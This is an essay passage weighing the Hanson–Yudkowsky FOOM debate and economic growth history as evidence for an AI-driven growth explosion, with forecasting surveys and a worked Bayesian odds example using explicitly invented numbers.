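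Yudkowsky has the better argument about the growth modes. Human minds drove growth in every economic mode, so a change in who does the thinking is where we should expect the pattern to fail. Hanson is right that giving up the pattern also means giving up the estimates based on it, but those estimates were never firm. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series didn't continue, Hanson put the chance that it wouldn't at between a quarter and a half.

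### Which events since 2008 bear on the dispute

Soon after GPT-4 came out, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with what had happened. The table gives the main points.

| Issue | Hanson expected | Yudkowsky expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts | Promising | Nearly worthless | Systems that learn from data overtook it |
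| Route to machine intelligence | Brain emulation, probably | AI, probably | AI is far ahead |
| Computing power | Very important | Much less important than algorithms | Progress relied on enormous increases |
| Sharing improvements between AI systems | Easy, because designs would converge | Hard, because designs would differ | Most leading systems use similar networks |
| Accumulated human knowledge | Essential | Good designs could do without much of it | AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing |

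The review gives Hanson a slight lead, mainly because of computing power and sharing. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a person. One commenter would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing old ones. Another argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's algorithms than from today's chips.

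The review concludes that it is wise to rely on concepts that have already made successful predictions. That is a fair lesson, but it gives little support to Hanson's growth forecast, because his successful predictions came from ordinary economic ideas about competition and shared standards, not from the sequence of growth modes. He also expected emulation to come first because he projected trends and accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success by other methods was many decades away. That expectation now looks mistaken, although he based it on the kind of evidence he recommended.

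METR's estimate that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic bears more directly on the dispute. If the estimate is right, progress sped up when machines took over some of the work, as Yudkowsky's rough reasoning predicts. But if Anthropic was only catching up with an improvement OpenAI had made earlier, as one critic suggested, the speedup looks more like Hanson's picture of ideas spreading between competitors. Neither man's main forecast has had a decisive test.

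### The presumption that growth stays steady

Growth history still helps to answer the objection that, because the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, a forecast of much faster growth seems to require extraordinary evidence.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, considered this objection in *Forecasting transformative AI*. By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future, and he focused on systems that could automate scientific and technological progress. He put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He found the objection reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. His main reply was that growth looks steady only if one ignores everything before the last few centuries.

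One can confirm this without fitting a curve. World output was about $74 trillion in 2019, in the 1990 dollars Roodman used. If it had always grown by 2% a year, world output in about AD 170 would have been one cent. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history, however unreliable the ancient figures are.

This is enough to refute the idea that the growth rate never changes, but it doesn't show that the next change will come soon or that machines will cause it. A rate that has risen can also fall, as Hanson now expects. Someone could also make the narrower claim that industrial economies grow steadily. Any reply to that claim has to address what machines would change, and evidence from the distant past adds little to it.

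In *A note on historical economic growth*, another post on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky considered what his argument would lose if the accelerating pattern turned out to be wrong. He thought the data fitted the pattern reasonably well but ambiguously, and he took seriously the doubts Garfinkel raised in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. If the pattern failed, he expected an account based on growth modes to replace it, and these could still bring enormous change this century. He quoted Hanson's calculation that even a "slow" new mode, with output doubling every two years, would last only forty years if it went through twenty doublings, which is more than any earlier mode went through.

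Losing the historical pattern would not affect the theoretical argument that machines could cause explosive growth. Karnofsky used the pattern as further support for that argument, so he thought that without it his conclusions would still look "about right" but the arguments for them would be "some amount weaker". This is a sensible assessment of the theory, but it is less convincing about the replacement forecast, because he admits there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

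The presumption of steady growth still influences forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual American growth of only 2.5%. Economists explained their forecasts partly by historical base rates (how often something has happened before), but also by slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages. Pointing out that growth was slower in the Stone Age responds to the argument from base rates, but not to the other reasons.

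### A worked update

Odds can illustrate how growth history affects someone's beliefs. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone updates on the evidence by multiplying their odds in favour of the claim by this ratio.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a machine intelligence revolution will happen this century. Suppose also that the technical evidence about brains, self-improvement and existing AI systems has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the evidence from growth history has a likelihood ratio of 2.

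| Evidence used | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Growth history only | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Technical evidence only | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Both, multiplied together | 20 to 9 | 69% |

On these numbers, the revolution is unlikely given growth history alone, and slightly more likely than not given the technical evidence alone. Adding growth history to the technical evidence raises the probability by 16 percentage points, but someone who left growth history out would have just as much reason to take the prospect seriously.

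The starting point matters about as much. Davidson estimated a 20% chance by 2100, based on how long people had been trying and how much research and computing power they had used, and Laplace's rule gives an even higher figure. Starting at 20% and using only the technical evidence gives 71%, slightly more than starting at 10% and using both kinds of evidence. Other starting points are far lower. Karnofsky considered a rough argument that any given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for the launch of a galaxy-wide civilisation. That is a different and more extreme claim, but someone who started at 1 in 1,000 here would reach only 2%, even after multiplying by both ratios.

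### When the evidence overlaps

The 69% figure is correct only if the two ratios are independent, meaning that the growth evidence would still have a ratio of 2 for someone who already knew the technical evidence. That is doubtful because Kremer's model of past growth and the models of an intelligence explosion both assume that more minds mean faster progress.

Suppose someone who has seen the technical evidence thinks this assumption is as likely to be true as false. They give the revolution a 53% chance if the assumption is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so their overall probability is the average, about 31%.

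Now add the growth evidence. Suppose it is twice as likely to appear if the assumption is true, and is relevant to the revolution in no other way. The probability of the assumption rises from one half to two thirds, and the probability of the revolution becomes

(2/3 × 53%) + (1/3 × 10%) ≈ 38%

The growth evidence has raised the probability by 7 points. Even if it proved the assumption, the probability could not exceed 53%, its value if the assumption is true. Multiplying by 2 to get 69% would count the same support twice.

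Some of the technical evidence does not overlap with growth history in this way. A machine that proves a theorem or finishes a week-long programming task is evidence about what machines can do, whether or not a million copies of it would speed up research. The overlap is greatest for claims that the revolution would be fast or large, which depend on the feedback between minds and progress. Growth history therefore adds the least independent support to these claims, even though people cite it most often for them.

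### The sceptic's numbers

A sceptic can accept the same method and reach a very different answer. If the sceptic assigns a ratio of 1.5 to the technical evidence and 1 to growth history, a starting probability of 10% rises only to 14%. A ratio near 1 means the sceptic thinks the evidence would be nearly as likely if no revolution were coming.

To defend these numbers, the sceptic has to reject several premises:

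- **High scores lead to whole jobs.** The sceptic thinks machines could keep improving at tasks with checkable answers and still fail at work that needs judgement.
- **More minds mean much faster progress.** Experiments, computing power and, as Thorstad argues, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could hold back even a vast number of machine researchers.
- **Capable machines transform the economy.** Slow adoption and tasks that only people can do could keep growth near its usual rate.
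- **Growth has a long tendency to accelerate.** The sceptic sees one speed-up around the Industrial Revolution and no reason to expect another.

If a sceptic rejects only the last of these, the growth ratio is near 1 and the 53% from the technical evidence does not change. The sceptic's case therefore depends mainly on premises about machines and how people would use them.

Many economists seem to reject the premise about the economy. When Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, far below explosive growth. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because of disagreement about the economic effects of very capable AI,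 and much less because of disagreement about how soon it would arrive.

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, doubts that the economists had fully absorbed what the scenario described. He also argues that sceptics can no longer claim to be the cautious side. He says people who distrust speculation should follow clear trends, and AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons are now rising very quickly. Yarrow Bouchard replied in the comments that a trend can't be used to predict the future without an explanation of why it will continue, and that revenue could rise quickly during a bubble or because of useful but narrow products. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Hanson's growth modes, but Bouchard is a sceptic making it against people who expect human-level machines soon.
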